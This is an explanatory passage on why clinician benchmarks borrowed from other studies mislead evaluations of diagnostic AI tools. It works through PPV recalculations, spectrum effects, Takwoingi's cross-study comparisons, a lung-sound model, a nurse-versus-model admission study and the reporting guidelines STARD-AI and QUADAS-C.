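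We can use these averages to check a recalculation from the section on knee pain. In the arthroscopy study, 87% of the patients had a torn ACL, and clinical examination had a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 75%. At the 4% prevalence in primary care, that sensitivity and specificity give a PPV of about 13%. If they shifted by the average amounts that Murad and colleagues found, sensitivity would fall to 82%, specificity would rise to 91%, and the PPV would be about 29%. The averages cover everything from blood tests to scans, so 29% isn't necessarily the better estimate for this examination. But assuming that sensitivity and specificity stay the same when prevalence changes could easily make the PPV wrong by a factor of two.

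The error can also go the other way. Usher-Smith and colleagues describe a hypothetical test for bacterial infection, which researchers first evaluate on patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic and controls with healthy ears from an orthopaedic clinic. Sensitivity and specificity are both 97%, which implies a PPV of 78% at 10% prevalence. In a second study, of a general population with that prevalence, sensitivity is 72% and specificity is 92%, so the PPV is only 50%. A family doctor who calculated the PPV from the first study's sensitivity and specificity would overestimate it, even using the correct prevalence.

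Adding more healthy people of the same kind would lower prevalence but leave specificity unchanged. However, prevalence tends to change along with other things that can affect specificity, such as how ill the patients are, who referred them, and which competing conditions they have.

Errors in the reference standard can produce the same pattern. Suppose a tool is right about every patient, but the reference standard is wrong about 5% of the sick and 5% of the healthy. Where half of the patients are ill, the tool's measured sensitivity is 95%. Where one in ten is ill, it is 68%, because almost a third of the supposed cases are healthy people wrongly labeled as sick, and the tool appears to miss all of them. Two studies can therefore use the same imperfect reference standard and still give figures that a developer can't compare.

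### How often cross-study comparisons go wrong

Takwoingi's *Meta-analytic approaches for summarising and comparing the accuracy of medical tests* (2016) measured the problem by comparing 52 pairs of tests in two ways. It compared each pair once using studies that gave both tests to the same patients (or, in one case, randomly assigned patients to one test or the other), and once using separate studies of each test. The work first appeared as *Empirical evidence of the importance of comparative studies of diagnostic test accuracy* (2013).

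The comparison used the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds of a positive result in a sick patient divided by the odds in a healthy one. Dividing one test's ratio by the other's shows which test discriminates better and by how much. In 10 of the 52 pairs (19%), the separate studies gave the opposite ranking from the direct comparisons. In 25 pairs, the two methods' estimates of the difference between tests were more than a factor of two apart.

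In oesophageal cancer, for example, endoscopic ultrasound was 4 percentage points more sensitive and 17 points more specific than PET when the two tests were compared across separate studies. In studies that used both tests, ultrasound was 14 points less sensitive and 3 points less specific.

Many of the disagreements could be due to chance, since some pairs had only three direct studies. But 13 of the 52 were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce two or three. Five of those 13 were reversals. The separate studies did not consistently favour the newer test, so a developer can't correct for the problem by subtracting a standard amount.

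A comparison of CT with magnetic resonance imaging for coronary artery disease shows how such errors can arise. Almost all the CT studies examined every segment of the arteries, but most of the magnetic resonance studies examined only the segments nearest the heart, so the two sets of studies measured different tasks under the same name. Takwoingi does not treat the direct comparisons as the truth, because they too can be biased, and the two sets of studies may have differed in other ways.

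Most of the pairs were scans or laboratory tests, so 19% isn't an estimate of how often a comparison between software and doctors would favor the wrong one. That rate might well be higher, because Takwoingi compared averages over several studies, while an unusual clinic can skew a developer's comparison of one tool's result with that clinic's figure.

### When a borrowed figure is still useful

A published figure costs nothing to use, whereas recruiting clinicians to assess hundreds of patients is slow and expensive. Sometimes no other figure is available. Takwoingi, Dinnes and colleagues point out in *An empirical assessment of the validity of uncontrolled comparisons* that separate studies may provide the only evidence for choosing between tests. In Takwoingi's later survey, 43 of 248 systematic reviews had found no study that compared the tests directly.

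A physician figure borrowed from another study can also show that a tool isn't ready, if the tool had the easier task and still did worse. Suppose a tool chooses among 15 diseases from tidy written cases and gets 60% right, while doctors in a general clinic, where a patient could have anything, get 80%. Its developer doesn't need a new study to know that it isn't ready. Similarly, if a tool does better than doctors under clearly harder conditions, that is some evidence in its favor. But neither conclusion follows when the side that did better also had the easier task, as with the fever model that got 85% compared with the 1975 clinic's 83%.

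If a borrowed comparison is unavoidable, the developer should make it less misleading by comparing sensitivity and specificity at matched thresholds, recalculating both PPVs at one stated prevalence, showing confidence intervals, and listing the remaining differences. Knee ligament diagnosis is a good test of these steps because the published PPVs strongly favour the clinicians.

| | Clinical examination, arthroscopy study | Dutch questionnaire model |
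|---|---|---|
| Published PPV | 96% | 72% |
| Prevalence in the study | 87% | 15% |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 83% |
| Specificity | 75% (6 of 8) | 94% (188 of 199) |
| PPV at 15% prevalence | 39% | 72% |
| Range allowing for uncertainty in specificity | 21–69% | 60–82% |

At the same prevalence, the examiners' 24-point lead becomes a 33-point deficit. The uncertainty ranges overlap, however, because the examiners' specificity was estimated from eight patients.

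The thresholds don't match either. The examiners were more sensitive and less specific than the model, which may only mean that they suspected a tear more readily. Nobody can change the examiners' threshold afterward, but a developer can lower the model's until it also detects 90% of injuries and then compare the specificities. Lowering it would change the PPVs in the table again.

Even then, the two studies would differ in their patients, the injuries they counted and their reference standards. The comparison shows that "96% against 72%" was no evidence that the examiners were better, though not which is better.

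### Lung sounds and a PPV for more than one setting

Developers can save readers some of this work by reporting the PPV at several prevalences. *Patient-level validation of a foundation-model pipeline for pediatric lung sounds* (Akbasli and Serin, 2026) does this for a model that detects crackles, wheezes and other abnormal sounds. The test set was 19,693 short segments of breathing from 736 children, which physicians had already cut out and labelled. The model detected 80% of the abnormal sounds with a specificity of 94%. With 16.7% of the sounds abnormal, the PPV was 72% (95% confidence interval 66% to 77%).

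Akbasli and Serin add that the PPV would be 58% if only 10% of the sounds were abnormal. They also give figures per child, the level at which doctors make decisions. If the model flags a child when it predicts that at least two of the child's sounds are abnormal, its sensitivity is 79% and its specificity 78%, which gives a PPV of 29% at 10% prevalence. The first and last columns of the table extend their calculation.

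| | PPV at the study's own prevalence | PPV at 10% | PPV at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single sounds | 72% (prevalence 16.7%) | 58% | 40% |
| Children | 64% (prevalence 33%) | 29% | 16% |

The range is plausible, since abnormal sounds made up 24.1% of the database's 2022 release and 5.3% of its 2024 release. The recordings also differed in other ways, including the typical length of a sound, and length affected the model's accuracy. From the shortest third of the sounds to the longest third, sensitivity fell from 89% to 53% and specificity rose from 87% to 98%. Even a table of PPVs like this one is only approximate, because each column assumes the same mix of short and long sounds.

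The study also tested whether the model could name a child's disease group from single sounds. The model was right 44% of the time, but always answering "pneumonia" would have been right 62% of the time. This comparison required no doctors, and Akbasli and Serin concluded that they had not demonstrated disease prediction.

The model did well at classifying clips of sounds whose start and end physicians had already marked. Akbasli and Serin call this "a task no clinician performs", so there is no physician benchmark for it. A developer should be wary of supplying one, because published figures for doctors using stethoscopes measure performance on a different task.

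### Nurses and a model predict the same admissions

*Comparing Machine Learning and Nurse Predictions for Hospital Admissions* (Nover, Bai and colleagues, 2025) compares nurses' predictions with a model's for the same patients. At six emergency departments of the Mount Sinai Health System in New York, triage nurses answered an extra question at the end of each assessment about whether the hospital would admit the patient. Over two months in 2024, 574 nurses recorded predictions for 46,912 visits. The researchers then ran a model, trained on earlier visits, on the same patients. The hospitals admitted 19.4% of them.

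| | Nurses | Model, 30% threshold | Model, 50% threshold | Predicting that everyone goes home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions correctly predicted, of 9,123 | About 5,900 | 6,455 | 4,137 | 0 |
| Admissions wrongly predicted | About 5,400 | 4,195 | 1,230 | 0 |
| Sensitivity | 64.8% | 70.8% | 45.3% | 0% |
| False positive rate | 14.3% | 11.1% | 3.3% | 0% |
| PPV | 52.2% | 60.6% | 77.1% | None |
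| Accuracy | 81.6% | 85.4% | 86.7% | 80.6% |

Accuracy is the least informative row. The nurses' 81.6% is one percentage point better than predicting that every patient goes home, and the model's best accuracy comes at a threshold where it misses more than half of the admissions. But at the 30% threshold, the model found more of the admissions than the nurses and raised fewer false alarms, so it was better however the two errors are weighted.

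Because the model produces a probability, its threshold can be set to match either the nurses' false positive rate or their sensitivity. At the nurses' false positive rate of 14%, the model would find about 75% of admissions, compared with the nurses' 65%. At the nurses' sensitivity, its false positive rate would be about 9%. Both model figures are estimates interpolated between the published thresholds.

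At the 30% threshold, the model was just under 4 percentage points more accurate than the nurses who saw the same patients. A benchmark from other studies would have made this lead look larger. Nover and colleagues cite a review in which triage nurses' accuracy ranged from 73% to 80.6%, which would have put the model 5 to 12 points ahead.

Even though the nurses and the model assessed the same patients, the comparison has limits. The model used coded past diagnoses, counts of earlier visits and admissions, and the nurse's own triage notes and urgency score. The urgency score was one of the strongest single predictors. The study therefore compares a nurse's yes-or-no guess to a model that combines the nurse's observations and the hospital's records, and it doesn't show how the model would perform without a nurse.

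Predictions counted as correct if they matched the hospital's decision on whether to admit the patient. That decision is easy to record, but it reflects doctors' judgment and not necessarily what the patient needed. A model trained on five years of those decisions has learned the hospitals' admission practices. About 13% of the visits in the study period had no nurse prediction, and those patients may have differed from the rest. No physician made a prediction, so a developer cannot quote the 81.6% as a figure for physicians.

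Nover and colleagues also found that adding nurses' predictions to the model lowered its accuracy slightly, from 86.7% to 86.2%. But the rule for combining them was crude. The nurse and the model had one vote each, and predicting admission took more than half of the votes, so apparently both had to agree. Under that rule, a nurse could overturn the model's prediction of admission but never add a patient whom the model had missed. The nurses also answered only yes or no, which doesn't record how confident they were, and an earlier study they cite found that nurses outperformed a scoring tool when they were confident.

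Whether the model's PPV is good enough depends on what the hospital does with a positive prediction. If it reserves a bed each time, about four in ten of those beds would be held for patients who go home, while others who need a bed wait in the emergency department. Raising the threshold to 70% would increase the PPV to 88% but find only 21% of admissions. Nover and colleagues suggest using the predictions to warn of a coming peak so that wards can bring in more staff. This use tolerates more errors because false positives and false negatives can partly cancel out. They did not measure any effect on beds, staffing or costs, although epocrates' headline, *AI triage tool lightens clinical load with early admission predictions* (2025), implies one.

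### What the guidelines require

*The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and Liu, 2025) sets out minimum criteria for reporting studies of AI diagnosis. The items in *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* include the tool's intended use and how it fits into an existing or new workflow. Those details determine which clinicians are the relevant benchmark, so a tool for triage nurses should be compared with a figure for triage nurses. Usher-Smith and colleagues note that the older STARD guideline also recommends describing how severe the patients' disease was, which readers need to know to judge the spectrum effect.

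TRIPOD+AI covers prediction models more broadly. Akbasli and Serin followed it in a study that contains no comparison with clinicians, so following it doesn't guarantee a physician benchmark, let alone a fair one. Both are reporting guidelines, which help readers spot a poor comparison but don't prevent a developer from making one.

QUADAS-C is a tool for judging comparisons between tests. Yang, Mallett and colleagues, in *Quadas-c*, designed it for studies that assess two or more tests together, because flaws in design, conduct or analysis can bias even those. One such flaw, according to Takwoingi, is letting whoever interprets one test see the result of the other. This happened with the dermatologists who saw the software's diagnosis before making their own. A clinician figure taken from a separate paper isn't part of such a study, so a favourable QUADAS-C rating for the tool's own study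 would not cover it.

Reviews of earlier research suggest that many studies omit information that readers need. Murad and colleagues examined 92 systematic reviews and found that only 14 discussed the spectrum effect. In Takwoingi's survey of reviews that covered several tests, half of the reviews did not identify which of their studies had compared the tests directly. These findings concern medical tests in general and do not measure compliance with STARD-AI, which appeared only in 2025.

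The most serious gap may be that same-patient studies rarely publish a full cross-tabulation. A review of comparative accuracy studies found one in only nine of the 90 that had used both tests on the same patients. This table shows, separately for the sick and the healthy, how many patients were flagged by both tests, by only one, and by neither. Without it, readers can compare two sensitivities but can't tell whether the tests miss the same people. The main tables in the Mount Sinai paper also give separate totals for the nurses and the model. If the roughly 3,200 admissions that the nurses missed were largely among the 2,668 that the model missed at its 30% threshold, a hospital would gain little by using both. If they were mostly different patients, using both could find far more admissions than using either alone.
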